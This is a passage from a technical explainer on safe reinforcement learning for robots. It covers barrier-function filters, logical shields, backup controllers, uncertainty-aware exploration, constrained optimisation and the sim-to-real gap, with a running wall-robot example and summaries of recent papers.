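With a reliable model, the barrier condition from the section on timing can act as a filter. At each step, a small optimisation finds the command $u$ closest to the policy's proposal that still meets the condition:

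$$u = \arg\min_{u'}\ \|u' - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(s)\cdot F(s,u') \ \ge\ -\alpha(h(s))$$

$F$ is again the rate at which the state changes. On many machines $F$ depends linearly on the command, which makes the problem a quadratic program that a computer can solve at every time step.

For a robot approaching a wall that can change speed instantly, the filter chooses the smaller of the proposed speed and $a$ times the distance to the wall. With $a = 5$ per second, the filter leaves a proposed speed of one metre per second unchanged at 50 centimetres from the wall and cuts it to half a metre per second at 10 centimetres.

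For a robot that controls its acceleration $u$, $h$ also has to subtract the braking distance, so $h = x - v^2/2b$, where $b$ is the strongest braking. The barrier condition then becomes

$$u \le b\left(\frac{a\,h}{v} - 1\right)$$

Suppose the robot needs 16 centimetres to stop from one metre per second, so $b$ is about 3.1 metres per second squared. At that speed, it may still accelerate gently when it is 40 centimetres from the wall, but at 36 centimetres it may only hold its speed. At 30 centimetres it must brake at about a third of full force, and at 16 centimetres it must brake at full force. A permitted command always exists, because full braking satisfies the condition wherever $h$ is not negative.

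If the controller samples fast enough or adds a margin, the guarantee holds from the first step of training and for any policy, even an untrained network that issues random commands. But the guarantee depends on the model. Suppose a wet floor halves the braking force and the policy keeps driving at full speed until the filter intervenes. The filter starts to slow the robot at 36 centimetres from the wall, and the robot now needs 32 centimetres to stop, so it could still avoid the wall. But the filter brakes gently at first, because its model predicts plenty of room to stop. By the time it requests more force than the floor can provide, the robot is about 19 centimetres from the wall and needs 22 to stop, so it hits the wall at roughly 0.3 metres per second.

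Some safety rules concern the order of events instead of a boundary in space. For example, a robot may have to stay out of a loading bay after an alarm until a worker resets it. Engineers can write such rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences, and translate them into an automaton, whose state records how much of a forbidden sequence has occurred. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a rule from the Atari game *Seaquest* that requires a submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The automaton for this rule has 31 states. Combining the automaton's state with the environment's state turns the rule into an ordinary set of states to avoid.

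A classical logical shield works out beforehand which actions are safe. Suppose the wall robot's distance is a whole number of cells and its speed is zero, one or two cells per step. Driving raises the speed by one, up to two, and braking lowers it by one, before the robot moves. A robot in cell 1 at speed two hits the wall in cell 0 even if it brakes. The computer marks such states, works backwards from them and forbids every action that leads to a marked state. A moving robot may therefore drive on only from cell 4 or further away. During training, the shield looks up the allowed actions in a table.

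The coarse model behind the table, called the safety abstraction, has to cover everything the real machine might do. If the model allows a brake command to fail at any step, then in the worst case the brakes never work, every moving state is marked unsafe, and the shield never lets the robot start. According to Goodall and Belardinelli, this worst-case reasoning limits classical shields to known environments or simple rules.

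### A trusted backup controller

Many machines already have a controller that is slow or wasteful but dependable. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) describes the Simplex architecture, which lets an unverified controller run the machine and switches to a certified backup when a monitor predicts a loss of safety. The engineer has to know from which states the backup can recover the machine, but does not have to understand the learned policy.

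Before each command, a predictive filter plans ahead to check that the machine could still reach safety afterwards. The wall robot with a 0.1-second time step travels 10 centimetres in one more step at full speed and then needs 16 centimetres to stop, so the filter allows full speed as long as the robot is more than 26 centimetres from the wall. If a command fails the test, the filter searches for a nearby one that passes. At least one passing command always exists, because the rest of the braking plan from the previous step is still valid. This reasoning no longer holds if the robot moves further than predicted. The computer must also finish planning before the next command is due.

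*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) builds on Simplex to train a policy on a physical machine. It shrinks the safe set by a fixed factor to get a smaller region where the policy may learn by trial and error. The space between the two boundaries is a buffer zone. When the machine enters it, a "teacher" takes control, steers the machine back into the inner region and returns control to the policy. The buffer leaves time for sensing, computing and the motors' response. For the wall robot, it would have to be more than 10 centimetres wide, because the robot could cross a narrower one between two measurements.

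The teacher is a simple feedback controller. Each time it takes over, the computer updates a physical model from the latest sensor reading and solves a set of matrix inequalities for a new controller. The proof assumes that the error of this model stays below a bound $\kappa$, which has to satisfy

$$\frac{(\phi+1)\,\kappa}{(1-\alpha)\,\phi} < \frac{(1-\chi)^2\,\eta^2}{\theta^2}$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the learning region relative to the safe set, $\theta$ is the size of the area in which the teacher works, $\alpha$ is a number below 1 that is smaller when the teacher corrects errors faster, and $\phi$ is a positive constant. The teacher steers towards a target at a fraction $\chi$ of the current state, so a smaller $\chi$ puts the target deeper inside the safe set. With $\eta = 0.6$, $\theta = 0.5$, $\chi = 0.3$, $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\phi = 1$, the limit on $\kappa$ is 0.07. At $\alpha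 = 0.9$ the limit is half that, so a slower teacher requires a more accurate model. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail in conditions such as a snow squall, and they add a mechanism that estimates the model error while the machine runs and compensates for it.

Researchers tested the method on a physical four-legged robot that had trained in simulation at 0.6 metres per second and then had to walk at 0.35. A policy from an earlier method, trained in simulation with random friction and delays, left the safe set on the real robot. The robot with the teacher stayed inside the safe set, even when people kicked it, pushed it or dropped payloads of about four pounds on its back. The evidence consists of plots and videos, which show that the method can work but not how often it would fail.

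A simulated test on uneven, icy ground compared the approach with alternatives after 4,500 training episodes. The robot had to pass four waypoints.

| Method | Outcome | Waypoints reached | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety built into the reward | Fell | 0 | – |
| Learned policy combined with a physical model | Collided | 1 | – |
| Runtime assurance (switching to a backup) | Fell | 2 | – |
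| Neural Simplex (switching to a backup) | Collided | 2 | – |
| Teacher alone | Succeeded | 4 | 55.5 s |
| Policy and teacher | Succeeded | 4 | 45.3 s |

Two methods with a backup controller failed, so having a backup is not enough if its model does not fit the ground. Mao and colleagues attribute their success to recomputing the teacher on the spot. The learned policy then took about ten seconds less and used about a fifth less energy than the teacher alone. The table gives only one outcome per method, so it is weak evidence of how reliable each one is.

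If no trusted controller exists, the agent can learn one. Goodall and Belardinelli train a backup policy alongside the one that pursues reward. The backup receives a penalty of 1 if it ever breaks the safety rule, however late, so minimising the expected penalty minimises the probability of a violation. At each step, the shield estimates the probability of a violation if the machine takes the proposed action and then follows the backup. It allows the action only if this probability is below the step's risk allowance. If the allowances of all steps add up to no more than $\epsilon$, and the backup is safe enough in the starting states, the probability of any violation is at most $\epsilon$.

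The theorem holds for any reward-seeking policy, but it requires the estimates to be correct. Goodall and Belardinelli consider three cases. If the transition probabilities are known, the guarantee holds from the start of training. If the agent has to estimate them, the guarantee is statistical and needs a certain number of visits to every combination of state and action. Apart from constants and a logarithm, this number is

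$$\left(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\right)^2 |S|$$

where $H$ is the number of steps within which danger must show itself, $\epsilon'$ is a tolerance below the step's risk allowance, and $|S|$ is the number of states. With $H = 10$, $\epsilon' = 0.001$ and 100 states, that is ten billion visits per combination, or about 32 years each at ten steps a second. As with tabular Q-learning, the combinations include accelerating into the wall, so the guarantee would come only after the collisions. In the last case, the agent estimates the danger directly without a model, and the guarantee is that learning eventually converges to a safe policy.

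The experiments used ten random seeds for each of the small grid worlds and similar tasks, and neural networks for *Seaquest* and a simulated navigation benchmark. The shield reached the required safety probability in almost all cases and fell short mainly in the larger environments. One media-streaming task required a safety probability of 0.96, and the shield with a known model reached 0.951, a gap within sampling error.

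A backup controller can also guarantee that a system reaches a goal. The method of Malaniya and colleagues switches between a trained policy and a fallback that is known to reach a goal and stay there, using the trained policy's value estimates to decide between them. The combination is also guaranteed to reach the goal, but Malaniya and colleagues state that it does not detect or prevent violations on the way. A wall robot using this method would reach its parking zone but might scrape along the wall first.

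### A cautious policy and calibrated uncertainty

A policy can be safe without being good, and a model can be useful without being exact. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, combine the two. They start with a cautious policy from a simulator or recorded data and learn a model of the machine that reports how uncertain it is about each prediction. In each episode, a new policy controls the machine as long as

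$$\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c_\tau \;+\; \gamma^t\, Q_c(s_t,a_t) \;<\; d$$

The sum is the cost so far, and $Q_c$ is a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the machine takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy. The estimate adds a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. When the total reaches the limit $d$, the cautious policy takes over.

Suppose a collision counts as 1 for the wall robot and the limit is 0.02. When the robot is 30 centimetres from the wall at full speed, the model predicts a 0.5 per cent chance that the cautious policy would still hit the wall. That contributes 0.005, and the penalty for uncertainty adds 0.03. The total of 0.035 exceeds the limit, so the cautious policy takes over. After more driving, the penalty falls to 0.01 and the total to 0.015, so the new policy may continue. The region in which the new policy may act grows as the model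 improves.

Wendl and colleagues proved that with high probability the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, and that the total reward lost grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The proof assumes that the noise in the machine's motion is Gaussian, that the dynamics, reward and cost change with the state at no more than a known rate, that the dynamics belong to a known class of functions of limited complexity, and that the cautious policy meets the limit under every model that is plausible at the start. The model's error bars must also contain the true dynamics. If the network is overconfident about the wet floor, the penalty is too small and the takeover comes too late.

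Even when the proof applies, it limits only the expected discounted cost of an episode, which is the weakest of the three meanings of "safe" in the opening section. The experimental results are at least given as undiscounted totals.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the penalty with a set of sampled models. The algorithm draws $M$ models at random from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to functions, and accepts a policy only if its cost stays below a tightened limit in all of them. If one of the samples is close enough to the real machine, the policy is also safe on that machine. New data narrow the samples down after each episode. Each policy must also visit states where the model is still uncertain, and exploration ends when no safe policy can do so.

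The proof again assumes Gaussian noise, a known class of possible dynamics and at least one policy that is safe under all of them with some margin to spare. For one sample to be close enough to the truth with probability $1-\delta$, the number of samples has to be at least

$$M \ \ge\ \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\!\big(1 - e^{-n(B^2/2+\varphi)}\big)}$$

where $n$ is the number of quantities that describe the state, $B$ limits how far the real machine may deviate from the prior model, and $\varphi$ grows as the samples have to come closer to the truth. For illustration, take $B = 2$, $\varphi = 3$ and $\delta = 0.05$. A machine with two state quantities needs about 66,000 samples, and one with seven needs almost five quadrillion. The experiments with Gaussian processes used 30. Vignola and colleagues call the bound a worst case and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice, which is an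 observation about the simulated pendulum and cart-pole rather than a guarantee.

Both groups tested neural-network versions on the same kind of fast remote-controlled car, which acts 60 times a second and has to reach a goal behind a barrier of tyres. Vignola and colleagues state that their network version is a heuristic that the theorems do not cover. It replaces the random samples with five networks, and nothing ensures that at least one of them closely models the real car.

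| | Wendl and colleagues | Vignola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting knowledge | Policy from a physical simulator; in a separate test, a policy from 25,000 recorded steps | 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but poor policy |
| Training runs | 5 | 3, with 75 episodes each |
| Cost | Kinetic energy on hitting a tyre, plus leaving the arena | Kinetic energy lost on hitting a tyre |
| Reported safety | Limit met throughout learning | Limit met throughout learning |
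| Reward | About twice that of the cautious policy | Higher than that of the starting policy |

These results show that a policy can improve on a real machine without exceeding a damage budget, but they do not show that the car never hit anything. Vignola and colleagues set a budget that allows light contact with the tyres. Both papers plot the cost as an average over the runs, which can stay below the limit even if one run exceeds it. Even 225 episodes without a serious collision would be compatible with a risk of 1.3 per cent per episode, and the policy changed from one episode to the next.

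Comparisons in the same studies give better evidence that uncertainty matters. When Vignola and colleagues checked the cost limit against only the average prediction, the car incurred higher costs during training, and the simulated pendulum and cart-pole broke their limits. The starting policy also speeds up learning. In a simulated navigation task, Wendl and colleagues found that agents learning from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes. An agent that started from a pretrained policy stayed safe with only a simple braking routine to fall back on, but it learned more slowly than one that could fall back on the pretrained policy.

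### A person at the stop button

If nobody can write down what is dangerous, a person can watch the robot and stop or correct it. This supervisor has to notice the danger unprompted and react in time, unlike Kosoy's advisor from the previous section, who acts when the agent asks.

Suppose a human supervisor needs 0.7 seconds to react. At one metre per second, the wall robot travels 70 centimetres in that time and another 16 while braking, so the supervisor has to press the button when the robot is still 86 centimetres from the wall. A good policy would also still be driving at that point, so the supervisor cannot tell it from one that is about to crash. To let the robot into its ten-centimetre parking zone and still be able to stop it there, the supervisor has to limit its speed to about 0.14 metres per second, which lengthens the two-metre run from two seconds to 14. Supervision therefore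 suits slow tasks, such as assembly with a robot arm, much better than fast driving.

Human supervisors also miss some dangerous moments. If these occur ten times an hour and the supervisor catches 99 out of 100, the robot still has an accident about every ten hours. The number of interventions is an ambiguous measure of progress because it falls when the policy improves but also when the supervisor gets tired or starts to trust the robot. It also includes cases in which the policy would have recovered by itself.

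Methods with formal guarantees also need human help. Vignola and colleagues note that their setting, in which every episode starts afresh, effectively requires someone to reset the machine by hand. A car that has to return to its starting line 75 times needs an attendant even if it never hits a tyre.

### What happens when the limit is only a target

Constrained-optimisation methods need no model, backup or supervisor. They solve the constrained MDP from the opening section by subtracting the cost from the reward with an adjustable weight $\lambda$. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm updates the weight:

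$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \beta\,(\text{measured cost} - d)\big)$$

where $\beta$ is a step size. The weight starts at or near zero and rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit, so the algorithm learns about danger by causing it.

The wall robot from the opening section shows how many collisions this can take. Braking late raises its discounted reward from 0.843 to 0.860. Suppose that braking late also causes a collision in 1.5 per cent of episodes, that braking early never does, and that the limit is 1 per cent. Late braking remains the better choice until the weight $\lambda$ exceeds 0.28. With a step size of 1, $\lambda$ rises by 0.005 per update, so the agent needs 57 updates before it switches to braking early. If each update uses 100 episodes, the robot has by then hit the wall about 85 times. The collision rate then falls to zero, $\lambda$ drops, and late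 braking becomes the better choice again. The policy keeps alternating between the two, and the average collision rate settles at the permitted 1 per cent.

Wendl and colleagues compared their method with two algorithms of this kind, which they describe as the standard choice for improving a policy that comes from a simulator. All methods started from the same cautious policy and were tested on five simulated tasks whose physics differed from the initial training. Their method always stayed within the limit during learning, while the other two sometimes exceeded it. A safe starting point is therefore not enough if the algorithm can move away from it before there is evidence that the new behaviour is safe.

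### What a filter does to learning

An agent can become dependent on a filter because the filter changes the data the agent learns from. Suppose the filter caps the wall robot's speed at 0.5 metres per second when the robot is ten centimetres from the wall. Proposals of 0.6, 0.8 and 1 metre per second all lead to the same movement and the same reward, so the agent doesn't learn to prefer the lowest. A policy that always proposes full speed can get as much reward as a careful one, but it crashes as soon as somebody switches the filter off.

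The records can also mislead the agent. Suppose the robot is ten centimetres from a wall and proposes one metre per second, but the filter cuts this to 0.5. If the agent stores the proposal with the outcome, the data will make driving at full speed that close to the wall look harmless. Storing the command the robot actually executed avoids this mistake. Algorithms that learn from other controllers' experience, such as DDPG, can use such records directly. The records are awkward for PPO, because its updates depend on how probable each action was under the policy that collected the data, and the filter's commands did not come from that policy.

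The designer can also choose where in the algorithm to place the filter. If the filter is part of the policy, the learning signal has to pass back through the correction to reach the network. Cao and colleagues point out that a filter that simply replaces the action blocks this signal, because the executed command no longer depends on the network's output. A barrier filter blocks only part of it. If the wall robot can also steer sideways, the cap on its approach speed removes the signal about approaching but leaves the one about steering.

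If the filter counts as part of the environment, any standard algorithm can run unchanged. But different proposed actions then have identical results, so the critic (the network that estimates the value of actions) has difficulty telling them apart. Cao and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 study by Markgraf and colleagues, expect this to bias value estimates and slow learning. They argue from the update equations, so they identify a weakness in both designs but don't establish which one reduces performance more on a real robot.

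One remedy is to train the agent to avoid being corrected. Goodall and Belardinelli assign a value of zero to every action that the shield rejects, which is the lowest possible value when rewards cannot be negative. Otherwise, they argue, the agent can get stuck proposing actions that seem valuable but never pass the shield. Wendl and colleagues end each simulated practice run at the point where the cautious policy would take over and credit the agent only with the reward that policy would earn from there on, so the agent can do better only by avoiding takeovers. On the simulated cart-pole and race car, the number of takeovers fell during training, and when the researchers removed this rule, safety costs stayed high.

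The agent can also learn from the teacher's corrections. Mao and colleagues store these in a separate memory and draw more training examples from it the closer the machine is to the edge of the safe set. In their example with batches of five, all five come from this memory at the edge and none at the centre. In a simulated cart-pole, learning from the corrections made training faster and more stable, and the teacher rarely had to act after episode 50. To test more directly whether a physical robot depended on the teacher, the researchers switched the teacher off in the first episode and again in the 20th, after about 300 seconds of walking. By the 20th, the policy kept the robot safe by itself. Switching the teacher off is the clearest way to measure dependence, but it is dangerous on a machine that can break.

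Cao and colleagues propose blending the two commands instead of switching between them:

$$\tilde a = (1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{policy}} + \lambda\,a_{\text{safe}}$$

The weight $\lambda$, which is not the $\lambda$ used in constrained optimisation, rises from 0 to 1 as the risk grows. The blend also multiplies the variance of the policy's exploration noise by $(1-\lambda)^2$, so the robot experiments less near danger. For example, ten centimetres from the wall, the policy might propose one metre per second when the safe command is zero and the limit is 0.5 metres per second. A weight of 0.5 then brings the speed exactly to the limit. If the proposals vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the designer accepts a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the limit, the formula gives a weight of 0.57, and the average speed falls to 0.43 metres per second.

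The learning signal still shrinks by the factor $1-\lambda$, so it fades near the boundary but does not vanish abruptly. In simulation, the method was about as safe as standard filters, and Cao and colleagues also used it to train a physical cart-pole. Because the transition is smooth, the limit holds only with a certain probability at each step, and the risk accumulates over a run. The design can also keep a hard check on individual actions.

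## Why a policy behaves differently in simulation and on hardware

Most engineers avoid dangerous practice on hardware by training the policy in a simulator. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a small drone on about 790 million simulated steps, or 91 days of continuous flight. Whenever the simulated drone hit something, a new episode began. They put only the finished policy on the real drone.

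This moves the safety problem to the match between the simulator and the machine, because a clean record in simulation counts for the real robot only as far as the two behave alike. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, define the sim-to-real gap of a policy $\pi$ as

$$G(\pi) = \psi_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - \psi_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

where $\psi$ is any measure of performance that engineers apply in the same way in both places. The choice of measure matters for safety. If the wall robot earns an average reward of 0.84 in simulation and 0.83 on hardware, the gap is tiny, yet the missing 0.01 may mean that it now hits the wall in one run out of a hundred.

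### Where simulator and machine differ

The table separates five causes of the gap, with an example of each for the wall robot.

| Cause | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameters | The real robot is 10 per cent heavier than the simulated one | Measuring the machine |
| Missing physics | The tyres flex under braking, but the simulated ones are rigid | A better model, if somebody knows about the effect |
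| Sensor noise and dropout | The range sensor gets no echo from a glass door | Adding realistic faults to the simulator |
| Timing jitter | A command that usually takes 20 milliseconds sometimes takes 60, and the robot travels four centimetres further | Measuring the delays and varying them in training |
| Chance | A wheel slips on dust | Nothing, so the robot needs a margin |

Simulators often leave out some physics on purpose. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), which transferred grasping policies from simulation to a real robot hand, explains that simulators mostly treat objects as rigid bodies with simplified surfaces, because accurately computing soft materials and many simultaneous contacts would take too long. It also found that cameras do not provide the exact positions a simulator supplies, and that the real motors exerted different forces from the simulated ones for the same command.

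*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) also lists the simulator's arithmetic as a cause. A simulator computes continuous motion in small steps, and the result depends on the method it uses. Suppose the wall robot brakes from one metre per second and needs exactly 16 centimetres to stop. With steps of 0.02 seconds, a simulator computes a distance of 15 centimetres if it updates the speed before the position, and 17 if it updates the position first.

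Engineers can rarely tell what caused a failure just by observing it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The estimate of the cup's position may be out of date, the grip may be unsuitable, or the command may have arrived late, and the missed grasp looks the same in each case.

### What more data can and cannot remove

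Suppose an engineer repeatedly drives the wall robot at one metre per second in an open room and brakes. The stopping distances average 16 centimetres, with a standard deviation of one centimetre. The estimate of the average has a standard error of half a centimetre after four tests and a tenth of a centimetre after 100. But even after 10,000 tests, individual stopping distances will still vary by about a centimetre.

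More tests reduce the uncertainty about the average, which is called epistemic uncertainty because it comes from a lack of knowledge. The scatter of individual stops is due to chance, or aleatoric uncertainty, so the designer has to allow a margin for it however many tests are run. If the scatter follows a bell curve, the robot will overshoot an extra 3.1 centimetres in one stop in a thousand, and an extra 4.8 centimetres in one in a million. But the bell curve is an assumption, and 100 tests provide almost no evidence about a stop that happens once in a million.

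Whether an event counts as chance depends on what the robot measures. A slip on dust is random for a robot that has only a range sensor, but a floor camera might show the dust in advance. Gao and colleagues note that an image can show an object's shape while leaving its mass and friction uncertain, and that a small push can reveal how the object responds. The wall robot could likewise tap its brakes at the start of a run, two metres from the wall, to find out how slippery the floor is. Designers can therefore add sensors or small test actions to turn some chance into ignorance, which the robot can then remove by measuring.

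### Fitting the simulator to the machine

Wrong parameters are the easiest cause to correct. In system identification, engineers record the machine's behaviour and choose the simulator parameters $\xi$ that reproduce it best:

$$\hat\xi = \arg\min_\xi \sum_t \big\| s_{t+1} - f_\xi(s_t,a_t) \big\|^2$$

Here $f_\xi$ is the simulator's prediction of the next state, given parameters $\xi$. One of these parameters is the wall robot's braking force. The engineer can measure it far from any wall, so safe tests can provide information about dangerous situations.

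Fitting a simulator to hardware tests can produce wrong parameters when the simulator leaves out some of the physics. Suppose the real brake takes 0.05 seconds to grip, but the simulated brake grips instantly. From one metre per second, the real robot needs 21 centimetres to stop, five before the brake grips and 16 after. An engineer who tests only at this speed will match the 21 centimetres by making the simulated brake weaker than the real one. At half the speed, the simulator will then predict a quarter of that distance, or 5.3 centimetres, but the real robot needs 6.5. More tests at one metre per second would only make the engineer more confident in the wrong parameter, and it takes a test at a second speed to show that something is missing.

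Some researchers train a neural network on hardware data to correct the simulator's errors. But Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) note in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* that the robot may lack the necessary sensors, such as torque sensors behind the gears, and that collecting the data may require a policy that already partly works on the real robot.

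Dulac-Arnold and colleagues use the term in a second sense, to mean training a policy that estimates a new machine's properties while running on it and adjusts its behaviour to them.

### The average simulator and the worst one

Measurement always leaves some uncertainty. Domain randomisation deals with it by training in many simulators whose parameters $\xi$ the computer draws from a distribution $p$, and looking for the policy with the best average return:

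$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\xi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]\Big]$$

A robust MDP replaces the average with the worst case. The designer specifies a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible transition probabilities, called the uncertainty set, and looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable member:

$$\max_\pi\ \inf_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

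Suppose the wall robot has two possible policies, and the fastest successful run scores 100. The fast policy brakes late. It scores 100 in 99.9 per cent of the simulators, but in the other 0.1 per cent the floor is wet, so the robot hits the wall and scores 0. The careful policy brakes early and creeps the last few centimetres, which takes five more steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, it scores about 95 in every simulator.

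Under domain randomisation, the fast policy scores higher, with an average of 99.9, and it would still score higher if the floor were wet in 4 per cent of the simulators. Under the worst-case criterion, the careful policy scores higher, with 95 against 0. Averaging allows slightly faster runs everywhere else to make up for a rare crash, as in the 2 per cent example in the opening section, while the worst-case criterion does not.

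Averaging over simulators also treats uncertainty about the floor as if it were random variation between runs. The 0.1 per cent is a share of simulators, but a particular floor is either wet or dry. If the robot works on a wet floor, the fast policy may crash in every run.

Conditional value at risk, which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention as a way to account for rare catastrophes, is an intermediate criterion that averages over only the worst outcomes. If the designer counts the worst 1 per cent of simulators, the fast policy scores 90 and loses to the careful one, but at 5 per cent it scores 98 and wins again. The preferred policy changes at 2 per cent, so the designer's choice of percentage determines whether the robot may crash on wet floors.

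Worst-case policies tend to be too cautious, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note, partly because the uncertainty set usually contains combinations that hardly ever occur. If friction, payload and battery are independent, all three fall in their worst 1 per cent in only one case in a million, yet the policy has to be built around that case. The formulation also lets the transition probabilities change at every step to whatever is worst at that moment. A real floor mostly stays the same during a run, so a robot that has just braked successfully has evidence that its next braking will work too, but a policy trained against the worst case at every step cannot use that evidence.

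Domain randomisation can also lower a policy's scores during training. In *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated quadrotor learned to balance an inverted pendulum, either with fixed parameters or with mass, inertia and motor response times that varied by up to 10 per cent either way. The policy trained with varied parameters averaged 398 points during training, against 428 for the policy trained with fixed ones. In 1,000 test episodes with randomised dynamics, it averaged 643 against 440. The test took place in the simulator, so it shows that randomisation prepares a policy for the kind of variation it trained on, but not that the policy will work on a real quadrotor.

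Randomising a simulator's physical parameters over wider ranges can slow learning. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues drew a new body parameter, such as the length of the pole on the cart, for each training episode. They widened the pole's range in four stages, from 0.9–1.1 to 0.3–3 times the normal length, and learning slowed on all four simulated bodies as the ranges grew. Da and colleagues warn that heavy randomisation can destabilise training. They describe a remedy called automatic domain randomisation, which starts with narrow ranges and widens them as the policy improves.

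### Effects outside the range

Neither criterion protects against an effect that the designer left out. If the designer includes only floors from dry to wet, the worst case is a wet floor, and a policy that is optimal for that range can still fail on ice.

Widening the ranges does not always help, because some effects do not correspond to any value of any parameter. Cha and colleagues show why by rewriting wrong parameters as extra forces. Suppose the real robot has mass $m+\Delta m$ and the simulated one has mass $m$. Under a driving force $u$, the real acceleration $\dot v$ satisfies

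$$(m+\Delta m)\,\dot v = u \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad m\,\dot v = u - \Delta m\,\dot v$$

A robot that is heavier than its simulated version by $\Delta m$ moves exactly like the simulated one with an additional force of $-\Delta m\,\dot v$, where $\dot v$ is its acceleration. On a robot with many joints, errors in friction, contact and motor strength can likewise be treated as extra torques. Randomising the simulator's parameters therefore amounts to adding torques from a family that the simulator determines, and it prepares the policy for the real robot only if the real mismatch belongs to that family.

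Cha and colleagues name three effects that simplified motor models fail to capture. Stribeck friction is resistance that falls as surfaces begin to slide. Hysteresis makes the torque a gear transmits depend on whether the load is rising or falling. Cogging is a pull between a motor's magnets and iron core that changes with the motor's angle. Drawing friction coefficients from a wider range cannot reproduce cogging, because simulated friction always opposes motion, while cogging pushes the motor forwards at some angles and backwards at others.

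Cha and colleagues add a small neural network to the simulator that turns the robot's current state into an extra torque for each joint. The network gets new random weights at the start of each episode, so the policy has to cope with different extra torques every time. The method needs no hardware data. They tested it on TOCABI, a 180-centimetre, 100-kilogram humanoid, and report that the policies handled unfamiliar floor friction, rough terrain and altered dynamics better than those from existing methods, both in simulation and on the robot.

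This covers more mismatches, but not all of them. The extra torque has a fixed cap, so a joint that loses more torque than the cap is still outside the range. The network computes each torque from the current state and the last action alone, so it can only approximate a gear whose behaviour depends on how the robot loaded it a second ago. Nobody knows the full mismatch beforehand, so only tests on the real robot can show whether the range was wide enough.

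### Noisy, stuck and dropped sensors

Faulty sensors are easier to simulate than gears. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues added three kinds of fault to their simulated bodies: random noise on every reading and command, sensors that stuck at their last value, and sensors that dropped out and returned a default value. They trained two algorithms with these faults for 30,000 episodes, with five random seeds each, so the algorithms had ample time to adapt.

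Stuck and dropped sensors both significantly lowered final performance. At low levels, stuck sensors did less damage than dropped ones, although the agent loses the same information in both cases. This is probably because an old reading is still roughly right. If the wall robot is moving at one metre per second and its range sensor sticks for one step, the reading is off by ten centimetres. If the sensor drops out and the default value is zero, the robot appears to be at the wall, wherever it is. If the default is the sensor's maximum range, the path appears clear and the robot accelerates. A stuck sensor loses its advantage over a dropped one with time, because after ten steps the old reading is off by a metre.

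When the researchers added up to 50 meaningless random numbers to the observations, the agents on three of the four bodies learned to ignore them and reached their usual performance, though this sometimes took a little longer.

Small faults add up on a robot with many sensors. In the mildest setting, each reading had a 1 per cent chance of sticking for one step and a 1 per cent chance of dropping out. If the four-legged robot's 78 readings fail independently, a 1 per cent fault rate alone means at least one is wrong in 54 per cent of steps. The mild versions of these faults and of the study's other disturbances, such as delays, left the agents close to their best performance when applied one at a time. Applied together, they cut D4PG's score by 21 per cent on the four-legged robot, 44 per cent on the cart with the pole, 48 per cent on the two-legged walker and 89 per cent on the humanoid.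 Testing a policy against one fault at a time can therefore make it look much safer than it is.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suggest treating the sensor's condition as a hidden part of the state, which a policy with memory could infer. A distance reading that stays the same for three steps while the wheels turn is a strong sign of a stuck sensor, but a policy that receives only the latest reading cannot detect this.

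### A safety guarantee, a humanoid and a drone

Mestres and colleagues have carried a probabilistic safety guarantee further towards hardware than most. Their algorithm puts a filter on the updates to the policy rather than on its actions. Let $V$ be the policy's expected safety cost per episode minus the limit, so that $V \le 0$ means the policy meets the constraint. After each batch of simulated experience, PPO proposes a change $\xi_{\text{PPO}}$ to the network's parameters, and the filter picks the nearest change that satisfies a condition:

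$$\xi = \arg\min_{\xi'}\ \|\xi' - \xi_{\text{PPO}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \alpha V + \nabla V\cdot\xi' + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\xi'\|^2 \le 0$$

With $h=-V$, this is the barrier condition from the earlier sections plus a term that limits the step size. It keeps the network's parameters, rather than the robot's position, inside a safe set.

The computer has to estimate $V$ and its gradient from simulated episodes. Mestres and colleagues proved that if the first policy is safe, then with high probability all later ones satisfy $V \le \bar c$, where

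$$\bar c = \zeta + \varepsilon + \frac{(\sqrt{d}\,\zeta' + \varepsilon)^2}{2\alpha(\beta - Lh)}$$

$\zeta$ and $\zeta'$ are the biases in the estimates of the cost and its gradient, $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance for sampling error, $d$ is the number of network parameters, $h$ is the largest step size, and $L$ limits how quickly the gradient changes. If the initial policy is unsafe, the violation shrinks towards $\bar c$ during training.

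The guarantee covers each policy's average safety cost in the training environment, which here is a simulator with randomised parameters, and does not extend to the hardware. The theorem would be most valuable for training on a real machine, where each intermediate policy can do damage, but in these experiments the intermediate policies ran only in simulation.

Even in simulation, the experiments did not meet the theorem's assumptions, as Mestres and colleagues acknowledge. One assumption is a minimum number of episodes per update, which has to be at least

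$$N \ \ge\ \frac{2\,d\,B^2\,\ln(4d/\bar\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

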